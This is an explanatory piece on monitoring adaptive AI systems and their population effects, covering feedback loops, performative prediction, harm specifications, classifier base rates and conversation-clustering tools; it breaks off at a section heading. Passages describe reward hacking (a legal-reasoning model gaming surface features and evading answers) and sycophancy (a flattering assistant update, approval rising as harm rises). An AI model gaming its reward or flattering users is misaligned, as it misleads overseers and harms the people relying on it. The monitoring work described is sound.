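# Monitoring adaptive systems in society: how to detect harmful behaviour and harmful effects on people

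## How an adaptive system and a population change each other

Monitoring means measuring something repeatedly to notice when it goes wrong. Monitoring an adaptive system means measuring both the system and the people it affects. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release, through learning, retraining or updates that use data about its users. A recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or products a person sees, is adaptive. So is a credit-scoring model that a bank refits on its own recent loans, or an AI assistant that a company updates using people's ratings. A printed tax table is not adaptive, because nothing taxpayers do will change it, or any error in it, before the next edition.

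An adaptive system that passes a test in March may behave differently by June, and so may its users, partly because of what the system showed them. The usual product check, which tests a sample once, can miss these changes. Harm can then build up across a population while each output still looks acceptable.

### The closed loop

The system produces an output, and a person responds by clicking, ignoring, borrowing, arguing or changing their mind. Software records part of that response. Engineers or an automatic process then use the records to retrain or update the system, so both the system and the person have changed by the next output. This cycle is called a closed loop, and it can be slow or depend on human decisions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a single deliberate release, which the company withdrew within days because the model flattered its users.

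De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the user's half of the loop as two equations, which give the person's visible behaviour (clicks, purchases, viewing time) and next internal state (tastes, opinions) as functions of the present state and the recommendation. The recommender receives only the behaviour, which reflects the state poorly. People cannot click on an item they never saw, so a missing click may mean dislike or mere lack of exposure. Items at the top of a list get more clicks because of their position. The next model trains on these records, so small distortions compound. A group that the model serves badly also engages less, so the model gets less data about it.

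Two kinds of measurement follow from this picture. A system output is what the system produces, such as an answer, a ranking, a score or an action. A population output is what people do, believe or undergo, measured across a group that the system affects. Suppose an assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a day, and an update raises the rate of a serious harm from 8 to 12 in every 10,000 conversations. Harmful conversations rise from 800 to 1,200 a day. A reviewer who reads one harmful conversation from before the update and one from after may find them equally bad, because only the number of such conversations has changed. Whether the people in those conversations are worse off two months later is a population output, which can't be measured from transcripts.

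Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, makes a similar distinction between kinds of oversight. A loan officer can catch a mistyped age by looking at the applicant's photograph, because the error affects only one decision. Oversight by an expert operator is less adequate when a news filter shapes the views of millions, or when a system harms third parties. His example is a driverless car that favours its passengers over pedestrians. Passengers could consistently give such a car excellent ratings, so the ratings would not reveal the harm to pedestrians.

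Population outputs alone are no better, because debt, loneliness and political anger all rise and fall for reasons unrelated to any software. A monitor (anyone watching from inside or outside the company) who sees only the rise cannot connect it with a particular update.

### Drift without a single bad recommendation

A small invented example shows how every output can pass inspection while the person moves a long way. Let a user's opinion x on some issue run from −1 to +1 and start at 0.1, barely in favour. After each recommendation u the opinion becomes

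x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1u

and the recommender shows a favourable item, u = +1, whenever x is positive. The first step takes x from 0.1 to 0.19. Each further step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to +1, so x is about 0.69 after 10 steps and about 0.89 after 20. An inspector who asks of each item "did this match the user's taste at the time?" will answer yes twenty times out of twenty.

The drift is visible only by comparison. If each item had been set to +1 or −1 by coin toss, the expected opinion after 20 steps would be about 0.01. Comparing the user with their own starting point, or with similar people who received something else, can reveal drift that checking each item separately misses.

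The example makes its result easier to reach by assuming that the user has no prior convictions and hears from nobody else, and that the recommender always reads the sign of x correctly. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) drops the first and last of these assumptions. Its user has a fixed prejudice, equal to their initial opinion, and each new opinion is a weighted average of the prejudice (weight α), the current opinion (β) and the position of the latest news item, which is either +1 or −1 (γ). The user clicks with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so agreeable items draw more clicks. The recommender cannot observe the user's opinion. It records the click rate for each position and shows the position with the higher rate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, usually 5%.

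Simulated histories split into two families, one in which the recommender mostly shows +1 and one in which it mostly shows −1. Within each family the expected opinion settles at

(α × prejudice ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

with plus for the first family and minus for the second. For a user with prejudice 0.30 and weights α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15, which is one of the settings they simulate, the formula gives 0.6 or −0.3. Random news would leave the same user at 0.15. So a mildly favourable person can end up twice as favourable or mildly opposed, and chance in the early clicks helps to decide which. Once the opinion has crossed to −0.3, the −1 items really do earn more clicks, and the recommender's records confirm its choice.

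In the toy example the opinion moves all the way to the end of the scale, but here the prejudice prevents that. Most simulated histories still finish more extreme than they began, and more extreme opinions bring more clicks. At an opinion of 0.6 the expected click rate is 77%, against 50% for random news. An operator could moderate the opinion by adding randomness, but would lose clicks, since raising ε from 5% to 25% would pull the opinion back to 0.4 and the click rate down to 60%.

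The model assumes that every headline moves the user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks on it. This looks odd, but it matters for monitoring. Rossi and colleagues chose this assumption because it means a balanced feed leaves the user unbiased, so any bias that develops in the model comes from the feedback loop. They consider this conservative, because a user influenced only by the headlines they clicked on would drift further.

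### From one user to a society

This gives only weak support to a claim about, say, a polarised electorate, as Rossi and colleagues acknowledge. Their user has no friends, their recommender cannot learn from similar users, and only recommendations change opinions. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, write that a single-user model is justified when users act independently and one person's recommendations do not affect others. News and politics are among the areas where that assumption is least safe. Details of the individual also matter a great deal. In Khritankov and Pilkevich's model, random noise in a user's interests does not stop a runaway loop, but occasional resets, in which the user loses interest, limit how far it goes.

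Even when people don't influence each other, population totals can hide changes in individuals. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions, recommendations can change individual opinions drastically while the distribution of opinions in the population stays the same. Suppose a hundred people with an opinion of +0.5 and a hundred with an opinion of −0.5 all swap sides. A survey that draws a new sample each time would show no change, so detecting the swap requires a survey that follows the same people.

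Influence between users can counteract a recommender's effects. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, model users who are influenced by both their contacts and recommended creators, while the creators shift their content towards their audience. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, a recommender that always matched content as closely as possible to the user's own opinion produced distinct clusters of users around creators. Matching content to the average opinion of everyone within three links of the user in the social network reduced clustering sharply and kept satisfaction high. Extending the range to six links also reduced clustering, but satisfaction fell considerably.

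Some of these results follow from the model's assumptions. In each user's opinion update, the weights on contacts and on recommendations add up to one, so raising one lowers the other. "Satisfaction" means how close the content is to the user's opinion, so the model can't represent a person who enjoys being surprised. Schüepp and colleagues also ran the model on real friendships among 4,039 Facebook users, but they assigned the users' opinions themselves.

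A recommender can also influence people who avoid it, through their friends. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a recommendation directly changes the opinions only of users who click, and a wary user clicks less each time their opinion moves too far from its starting point. Clicking less limits the drift, and under some conditions the user eventually stops clicking. But their friends keep clicking and pass on the influence of the recommendations. People who have stopped using an app are therefore not an unaffected comparison group for those who still use it.

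The effect of a recommender also depends on the starting population. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates many users who affect each other only through the recommender, which is more likely to show them content that is popular with others. An initially neutral population was more prone to polarise, an already polarised one did not become more so, and viral content reduced polarisation. The last finding goes against the common complaint that viral content polarises people, but users in the model never argue with each other. Given the first two findings, the same recommender may have different effects in two countries, so it is worth measuring polarisation in each before launch.

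Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend the one-user model to a network with several topics and ask what happens when a designer optimises a stated objective over the long run. The objective rewards engagement and penalises polarisation, departure from the opinions people would otherwise hold, and heavy exposure. With uniform weights, and leaving aside a further penalty on mismatched content, the design is sure to be well behaved if

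4 × (polarisation weight + departure weight) × exposure weight > (engagement weight)²

If engagement outweighs the penalties, that guarantee no longer holds. A policy can then be optimal by the score it is meant to maximise while opinions grow without limit, or no optimal policy may exist. Without the recommender, opinions in this model always settle.

None of these papers estimates its parameters from the behaviour of people on a real platform. They are good evidence that certain harms are possible and that certain measurements would miss them, but finding out whether a particular platform has polarised a particular country requires data from that country.

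### Performativity

Besides changing opinions, a system's prediction or other output can change the outcome it is later judged against. This effect is called performativity. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate for the risk, which makes default more likely.

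The main concept in Perdomo and colleagues' work is the distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a person's data into a prediction. D(θ) is the distribution of people's features and outcomes after a model with those parameters is deployed. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution D, but in this framework the distribution depends on the model. The fair test of a model is therefore its average error on D(θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call its performative risk.

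Each time the bank retrains, it fits a model to the data that the last model produced, and deploying the new model changes the data again. If the error measure is smooth and strongly convex, and the population does not react too sharply to small changes in the model, repeated retraining converges to a performatively stable model, one that is already the best fit to the data it generates.

A monitor should not be reassured when a system becomes stable, as a loan version of the paper's coin-flip example shows (the numbers are invented). Two groups of borrowers would default at rates of 70% and 30% if the bank gave everyone the same score of 50%. Each point that a group's score rises above or falls below 50% moves its true default rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. The first model scores the riskier group at 70%, and 74% of them default. The retrained model scores them at 74%, and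 74.8% default. With further retraining, the score and the default rate converge at 75%. The model is then accurate, retraining changes nothing, and an alarm on prediction error would not go off. Yet in every hundred borrowers, five more default in that group than would have under equal scores, and five fewer in the other.

Directly minimising performative risk widens the gap. In this example, the best model by that measure would score the riskier group at about 83% and produce a default rate of nearly 77%, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

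Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong, and the fall in accuracy is a good sign. The error rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so evaluators need causal methods.

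The basic framework does not fit the opinion models because it treats D(·) as fixed. Under that assumption, deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe as a lack of memory. In the toy example, the user's opinion carries over from one step to the next, rising from 0.1 on the first day to 0.89 after twenty steps with the same recommender. The framework suits responses that settle between updates, as when drivers crowd onto a recommended route. Slow changes in belief or habit need a version that tracks the population's state, and the survey covers such versions.

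### Three places for a sensor

A sensor here is any regular source of measurements, such as a software log or a telephone survey. Sensors can be placed at three points in the loop.

A sensor at the system records outputs, versions, training data and objectives, but it cannot measure users' opinions. For the news reader whose opinion settles at 0.6, it would show a feed in which 95% of the items take one side. It could also record the weights in the objective, which someone can read before the system launches and starts to change users' opinions.

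A sensor in the population measures that opinion, defaults or graduation, and it can include people who never use the system. It would measure the reader's opinion at 0.6 but could not show whether a recommender or another person had influenced it.

The third place for a sensor is the link between the system and the population. A sensor there records which person received which output, from which version and when, and what the person did next. The record has to include items that people saw and ignored, because in Rossi and colleagues' model an unclicked headline influences the reader as much as a clicked one. For the bank, it would link each borrower's score to the interest rate charged and the repayments that followed. Without the interest rate, an analyst cannot investigate whether the score predicted a default or helped to cause it. The record covers only direct contact with the system,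 so it omits people who hear the content second-hand from friends. Any change in them can be detected only by measuring the population.

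## Deciding what counts as harm and choosing what to measure

People have to decide whether a change that a sensor detects is bad. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, describes a monitoring system as something that compares outputs with expectations people have written down beforehand and flags mismatches. Anomaly detection, which banks use to spot odd card payments, cannot supply those expectations because it learns what usually happens, which may be unacceptable. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, report a similar distinction from the social sciences between norms that describe what people do and norms that state what they should do.

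For the invented assistant from the previous section, the baseline, or the level expected when nothing has gone wrong, is 8 harmful conversations in every 10,000. Staying at that rate for a year does not make the rate acceptable.

### A specification for the invented assistant

A monitoring specification is a short written statement of what to watch and what would count as a problem. Filling one in requires naming the harm. Suppose the assistant sometimes encourages people to stop taking a prescribed medicine without talking to the prescriber. All the entries below are invented.

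| Item | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm | People become ill after stopping a medicine they need, with the assistant's encouragement |
| Who bears it | Users on long-term medicines, and the relatives who look after them |
| Indicator | Conversations per 10,000 in which, according to trained reviewers, the assistant encourages a user to stop a prescribed medicine without consulting the prescriber |
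| Baseline | 8 per 10,000, or 800 a day, averaged over the eight weeks before the update |
| Smallest change that matters | A rise of 4 per 10,000, or 400 more conversations a day |
| Who decides | A panel of doctors, pharmacists and patients; the company's engineers advise but do not vote |

The indicator comes from transcripts and is only a proxy for the harm. If users began to follow the assistant's advice twice as often, the harm would double but the indicator would stay at 8.

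The smallest change that matters is a judgement about people and can't be derived from statistics. The panel has to decide whether 400 more such conversations a day would justify withdrawing an update. It should know that halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of conversations that reviewers must read. It should also decide before the update goes out, because a company that has already seen the rate reach 12 can always find a reason to call 4 a small number.

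The definition of the harm also needs worked examples, so that two reviewers reading the same transcript usually agree on what "encourages" means. If the law defines a serious incident, the company's definition should cover at least those cases.

### Choosing the indicator and the limit

Reviewers can count harmful conversations the day after an update. Hospital admissions data is a more direct measure of harm, but it arrives months later and is also affected by a bad flu season. A sensible approach is to base alerts on the early indicator and periodically use the late one to check that the early one still tracks the harm.

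Some harms have no good early indicator. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) distinguishes acute harms, which a discrete action causes quickly, from structural harms, which build up in a population through repeated exposure. A moderator can find a threat in a message, which is an acute harm. But if teenagers' mental health declines after two years of watching ordinary videos, the harm is structural, and there may be no single video to count.

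Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose teenagers hold 5% of the assistant's conversations, and an update triples their rate of harmful conversations from 8 to 24 per 10,000 while everyone else's stays at 8. The overall rate rises only to 8.8, far short of the 4-point rise in the specification, yet the number of harmful conversations with teenagers rises from 40 to 120 a day. Lubin and Gilbert therefore want evaluators to name the groups at risk in advance and to sample extra people from the small ones. Each added group requires more reviewing and raises the chance of a false alarm, so the list has to be limited.

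The limit can be a fixed level or a change from baseline. If the company compares each month with the month before and reacts only to a rise of 4, a rate that rises by 1 a month will go from 8 to 20 in a year without triggering an alarm. Comparing every month with the same eight weeks before the update would detect the rise in the fourth month. A fixed ceiling would also detect it eventually, but a ceiling of 15 would miss the jump from 8 to 12. Using both kinds of limit takes little extra work because they need the same data.

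### Why user approval cannot be the alarm

Approval is a convenient indicator because companies already collect it as thumbs up and thumbs down, but it can rise when an assistant does more harm. Suppose the company also trains the assistant to earn more thumbs up. Among users who want to stop their medicine, say 90% approve when the assistant agrees and 60% approve when it suggests calling the doctor. If the update shifts 4 in every 10,000 conversations from suggesting the call to agreeing, overall approval rises by about 0.012 percentage points, and the harm appears on the company's chart as a very slight improvement. These figures are invented, but users do give favourable ratings to some conversations that weaken their judgement, as the next section describes.

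*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the general form. Let r\*(x, y) be the real value of output y in response to prompt x. Developers can't observe it, so training raises a substitute r̃(x, y), built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. The survey defines the proxy gap as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Early in training, r̃ and r\* tend to rise together. With further optimisation, the system moves towards outputs that score well for superficial reasons, and r̃ can keep rising while r\* falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An analyst who has only r̃ cannot calculate the gap between r̃ and r\*.

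*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) applies this to the charts that engineers watch during training. It cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the training score kept rising while quality, as measured by a second scoring model, fell. The experiment is good evidence that a separate measure can expose a problem hidden by the training score, but because that measure was a model and not a panel of people, it is weaker evidence about how people would have judged the outputs.

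*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which training a model on legal reasoning rewarded surface features of legal writing and carried no penalty for declining to commit to an answer. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to answers. On 84 held-out examples its training score rose but its accuracy fell, so someone watching only the training score would have reported progress. The share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the entire loss of accuracy, so the model may have kept its legal knowledge.

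The alarm needs an indicator that nobody uses to train the system or to choose which version to release. People more easily forget the second restriction. If a company tests ten candidate updates and releases the one with the lowest harm rate, part of that low rate is luck, so reviewers need to measure it again on a fresh sample after release.

### Equal treatment and equal impact

Counting harmful outputs works when each one causes harm on its own. In lending, hiring or schooling, the harm may lie in how people fare over years of dealing with the same system. In *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) take two ideas from American civil rights law and apply each to a different part of the closed loop.

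Equal treatment concerns one pass through the loop. The system gives everyone the same information, and in the strict definition everyone's resulting action is also the same. Equal impact concerns the long run. Let y_i(j) be person i's action at step j, for example 1 for repaying a loan and 0 for not repaying. Equal impact requires that the average

[y_i(0) + y_i(1) + … + y_i(k)] / (k + 1)

approach a fixed number r_i as k grows, that r_i not depend on where the person or the system started, and that r_i be the same for everyone. A weaker version compares only people who share some attribute that the law does not protect, such as income.

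Equal treatment and equal outcomes can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case that Zhou and colleagues cite, the city of New Haven gave its firefighters the same promotion test, then declined to use the results because pass rates differed by race.

The requirement about starting points depends on a property called ergodicity. A loop is ergodic in this sense if it eventually settles into the same statistical pattern wherever it began. People's fortunes still go up and down, but early luck stops mattering. The news reader in Rossi and colleagues' model lacks this stability, because chance in the first few clicks helps determine where the same person ends up.

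Zhou and colleagues' credit example starts with a lender that applies the same rule to everyone, offering up to $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone who has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group earns $12,000 a year and has a 10% chance of defaulting each year, while another earns $50,000 and has a 2% chance. After ten years, about 35% of the first group can still borrow, compared with 82% of the second. An inspector who checked any single decision would find the rule correctly applied.

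If the lender instead offers three times a person's salary, the poorer group can borrow $36,000 and the richer group $150,000, which is unequal treatment. But 82% of each group can still borrow after ten years if the smaller loans bring the poorer group's default rate down to 2%. The choice of multiple matters more than the example suggests, because three times salary is below $50,000 only for people earning less than about $16,700, and the new rule lets everyone else take on more debt. The choice of outcome matters too, because the two groups now match on defaults and access, but the richer one can borrow about four times as much. Equal impact also only compares groups, so a system that harmed everyone equally would pass.

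Zhou and colleagues simulate a version of the example with 1,000 households, using American income data by race for 2002 to 2020. Every household gets a mortgage offer in the first two years. After that, the lender refits a scorecard each year, using past defaults and whether income exceeds $15,000, and refuses anyone who scores below 0.4. Across five runs, default rates fall towards a similar level for all three racial groups in the data.

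This is weaker support for equal impact than it looks. The simulation draws a new income for each household every year, so few households stay poor for long. Under the paper's sample scorecard, a household with an income of $15,000 or less scores at most zero, so the lender refuses it whatever its record. Defaults count only when the lender has made an offer, so refusing poor households can hold down a group's default rate. A monitor of equal impact in lending should track refusals as well as defaults.

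### What a finite record can show

The formula for equal impact describes a long-run average, which is a limit over infinitely many steps, but every real record is finite. Changing the first thousand terms of a sequence does not change its long-run average, so a thousand steps of data cannot determine that average without an assumption about how the loop will behave later.

Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, offer software for testing one such assumption on a model of the loop. Take two copies of the loop in different states, x and x̂, and apply the same random event to both. The loop is ergodic if the distance between the copies shrinks on average, for every pair of states, by at least some fixed factor C below 1:

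Σ p_m × ‖F_m(x) − F_m(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖ < C

Each F_m is one possible way for the loop to move, and p_m is its probability. In the previous section's toy example, a user with opinion x moves to 0.9x + 0.1u after seeing item u. If the same coin toss picks u for both copies, the gap between any two starting opinions shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the loop passes the test. If the recommender instead follows each user's taste, opinions of 0.1 and −0.1 become 0.19 and −0.19, so the gap nearly doubles in one step and the two users move toward opposite ends of the scale.

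The software estimates C by running simulations. When the loop is ergodic, a longer simulation gives a better estimate of the long-run average. When it isn't, finding any reliable estimator is hard, Nazarov and colleagues warn. Size is also a difficulty for neural networks, because methods with a guaranteed error bound can handle widths and depths only in the hundreds, and methods that work at any size have no such guarantee. A pass also applies only to the model of the loop, including its assumptions about how people respond.

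Real data can still show how large the gap between two groups has been so far and whether it is narrowing. They can also show whether later outcomes depend on early ones, if evaluators follow people who had one early refusal and similar people who had none. If the outcomes of these two sets of people are no closer after five years, waiting for equal impact is hard to defend. Each major update starts a somewhat different loop, so an average across several updates may describe none of those loops. A specification should therefore name a period, such as "the gap in refusals over 24 months", rather than use the theory's infinite limit.

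### Building the limits into the system

Several authors want such limits to do more than trigger an investigation. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) borrows from control engineering, where a controller keeps a temperature or pressure within set bounds. Its framework has six layers. The lowest turns a value into indicators and gives each one a limit. In hospital triage, fairness becomes, in part, a rule that the share of urgent cases the system misses must not differ by more than a small number ε between any two groups. The middle layers model side effects, build in safeguards, track how far people rely on the system, and audit it in use. At the top, a governance board, advised by a council of affected people, approves the limits and authorises retraining or a return to an earlier version. When an indicator crosses its limit, the framework calls for the smallest intervention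 that brings it back within it.

Basir's illustrative scorecard caps "fairness drift" at 0.05 and requires "autonomy" of at least 0.80. Fairness drift is the distance between the system's current predictions for a group and its predictions at the start. A system that was unfair on its first day and never changed would score zero, the best possible score, while one that became fairer would count as drifting. Whether a system passes can therefore depend on whether a measure is compared with a fixed limit or with its starting value.

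Lubin and Gilbert start from public health and social media. Platforms already run a loop that adjusts the product to raise engagement, and they propose a second loop, a "breaker", that uses measures of population health to constrain the first. Their nine steps resemble the specification above, including the effect size that triggers action and the groups that every evaluation must cover. They add evaluators independent of the product team, and procedures for escalating problems and revising the rules. A platform's duties grow with its size, from a written plan at 1 million monthly users to monthly enforceable assessments at 100 million. Individual features don't have to pass the test, because the company may trade one change against another as long as the total effect on, say, teenagers' mental health does not get worse. If evaluators compare each quarter only with the last, they can miss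 harm that builds up gradually, as described earlier. Keeping a group of users off the changes for longer would help to solve this.

Both proposals conflict with the rule about training signals. Basir adds the constraints to the quantity that training minimises and uses the same constraints for auditing, and Lubin and Gilbert want their metrics included in the product's optimisation cycle. Once engineers tune a system to keep an indicator within its limit, that indicator becomes less useful as a warning, so someone has to reserve a different one for monitoring.

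Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, accepts part of this criticism. He writes that tuned constraints can be distorted and that harm can accumulate from steps that each comply with the rules. He proposes defining states that the system must never reach and restricting its actions until no sequence of permitted steps leads there. This is the right kind of rule for the drifting user in the toy example, but proving that the system can't reach those states requires a model of how people respond, and the proof is only as good as that model. Basir's first paper leaves implementation and evaluation to future work, and Lubin and Gilbert's scheme is also a design, so neither comes with evidence that it reduces harm in practice.

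### Measurement and disagreement

Lubin and Gilbert argue that usable instruments exist for measuring such things as autonomy and social trust, in reply to the objection that nobody can measure them well enough to enforce a limit. Doctors screen for depression with a two-item questionnaire, and survey researchers have asked for years whether most people can be trusted. Large platforms already survey their users. Public health offers a precedent, since nineteenth-century reformers counted deaths and acted on the counts before scientists agreed on germ theory.

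The reply works better for some quantities than for others. Depression questionnaires have a track record outside the platform, but Basir's "autonomy" measure does not, and his paper gives two formulas for it. One subtracts the share of user actions that are forced or irreversible, and the other subtracts the share of decisions made without meaningful human review. A benefits office where staff could reverse every decision but never reviewed any might score well on the first and close to zero on the second. Until someone shows which version tracks a harm, a limit of 0.80 has little meaning. Even good surveys miss some people. Lubin and Gilbert concede that many at-risk groups will be impossible to measure, and that violent extremists, for example, are unlikely to fill in questionnaires.

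Disagreement about what is harmful is harder to address, because better instruments don't remove it. Lubin and Gilbert suggest starting with mental health and social trust, which they regard as apolitical. That is plausible for mental health but less so for trust, since people who learn of real corruption in their city may justifiably trust others less. Lubin and Gilbert accept that people will disagree about metrics, but insist that companies must not choose the metrics alone. Basir's board and council serve the same purpose.

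A specification can't end the disagreement, but it can make it explicit so that people can debate it. For example, a lender can measure and publish both equal treatment and equal impact while a legislature or a court decides which should prevail. In the invented assistant's sheet, the phrase "without consulting the prescriber" is a compromise. Some patients would object to any rule that treats stopping a medicine as a mistake, and some doctors would want to count every conversation that fails to discourage it. The panel should record who objected and set a date to review the definition. If the panel changes it, reviewers will have to re-score old conversations before anyone compares a new rate with the baseline of 8.

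## Watching what the system does

### Logs and random samples

The easiest record of a system's behaviour to collect is its log, the file in which the software records each event as it happens. For the invented assistant, which sometimes encourages people to stop taking a prescribed medicine, an entry might give the time, the model version, the number of messages and the user's rating. Logs cover every conversation. If the harm rate jumped on a Tuesday, investigators can check the log to see whether engineers released an update on the Monday. They can't tell from the log whether the advice in any conversation was dangerous, because they would need to read the text.

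By the time someone wants to read the text, the company may have deleted it. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with its assistant, Claude, for a limited period. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) therefore had to trace a trend over a year using conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. Records can also leave people out. OpenAI Signals (OpenAI, 2026), a set of published statistics on who uses ChatGPT and for what, excludes users who give an age under 18 and anyone who has opted out of training. A harm monitor with the same exclusions would miss every teenager who gave their real age, including those whose harm rate tripled in the previous section's example.

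Reviewers who read a random sample of conversations can notice harms that nobody thought to look for, and the share of harmful conversations in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. This method works less well when harmful conversations are rare. If 8 in 10,000 conversations are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 45% of the time. A sample of 10,000 should contain about 8 harmful conversations before the update and 12 after it, but about one in nine samples from before the update would contain 12 or more by chance. Reading 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours.

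Reviewers can read fewer conversations if they know which kinds are likely to be harmful. Suppose 10,000 of the assistant's million daily conversations are about stopping a medicine, and all the harm occurs there. Then 8% of those conversations are harmful before the update and 12% after it. A random sample of 1,000 from each period should contain about 80 harmful conversations before the update and 120 after, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But reviewers who read only these conversations would miss a new harm in conversations about debt, so they should still spend some of their time on a random sample of all conversations.

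### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

An automated classifier is a program that can read and label all million conversations. Today it is often a language model with written instructions describing the harm. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it leaves unflagged. Suppose the invented assistant's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

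On an ordinary day it flags 720 of the 800 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,200 harmless ones, or 999, so only 42% of the 1,719 flagged conversations are harmful. This is the base-rate problem. When a harm is rare, even a tiny error rate among the many harmless cases can produce more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical screening, where a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

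False flags waste reviewers' time and make it harder to see a change. The table compares an ordinary day with two others. All the figures are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Harm rises by half | Specificity slips to 99.85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 720 | 1,080 | 720 |
| False flags | 999 | 999 | 1,499 |
| All flags | 1,719 | 2,079 | 2,219 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 42% | 52% | 32% |

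When the harm rises by 50%, flags rise by only 21%, because the number of false flags stays the same. A drop in specificity of just 0.05 percentage points raises flags by 29%, even if the harm does not change. Someone watching the number of flags would therefore react more strongly to the drop in specificity than to the increase in harm. Such small drops are easy to cause. A news story about a drug recall could bring in thousands of harmless questions about stopping medicines, or an update could change the wording of the assistant's warnings so that they resemble the advice the classifier looks for.

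If engineers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct for them. Let r be the true rate of harm. The share of conversations that the classifier flags, f, consists of correct flags and false ones:

f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of screening tests. On the ordinary day, f is 0.001719, so r is 0.000719 / 0.899, or 8 in 10,000. On the day when the harm has risen, the formula gives 12 in 10,000.

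If specificity has fallen and the analyst still believes it is 99.9%, the formula gives 13.6 in 10,000, which makes the jump look bigger than it is. The analyst therefore has to know specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Measuring it that precisely takes tens of thousands of human labels on harmless conversations, and each update may change specificity again.

### Human review

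Checking a sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 400 of them, which takes 20 hours, they should find about 168 harmful ones on the ordinary day, 208 after the real rise and 130 after the drop in specificity. Multiplying the share they confirm by the total number of flags gives about 720, 1,080 and 720. This confirmed count rises with the harm and stays the same when only specificity changes.

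The confirmed count still depends on the classifier's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the count would fall from 720 to 480 and the assistant would look safer. Searching at random for missed cases is slow, since only about 1 in 12,500 unflagged conversations is harmful. It is better for reviewers to lower the classifier's threshold for a day and read the extra conversations it flags, or to test it on conversations already known to be harmful and count how many it flags.

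Human reviewers can judge context, but they disagree. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in serious mental-health situations, and reports that they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two reviewers who each approved 70% of responses at random would agree 58% of the time. When experts disagree this often, the labels treated as correct when testing a classifier depend partly on which expert supplied them.

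### Clustering and Clio

A classifier finds only what its instructions describe. To look for other patterns, analysts can group similar conversations (clustering) and examine the groups. Clio, a tool that Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this without letting researchers read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the method under the name Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The software counts the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. Researchers see only the descriptions and totals, and the software drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.

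Sharma and colleagues used Clio and measured the similarity of texts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then sorted the texts with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, each around its own centre. The groups revealed a mistake in one of their classifiers that the number of flags could not have revealed. They had designed the classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but one of the more common groups contained users who did the reverse and required Claude to call them "Master".

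Clustering can put ordinary conversations into groups that describe problems. Anthropic warns that this happens when a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, because Claude will name one, however trivial. Researchers can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable" or by running a classifier first. Group descriptions also tend to reflect the worst interpretation, partly because the prompt used to generate them slightly favours groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic discarded all the results from one question because it suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading.

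The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides a new harm that has so far affected only a dozen people. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies, which will also hide harms that have affected larger groups.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

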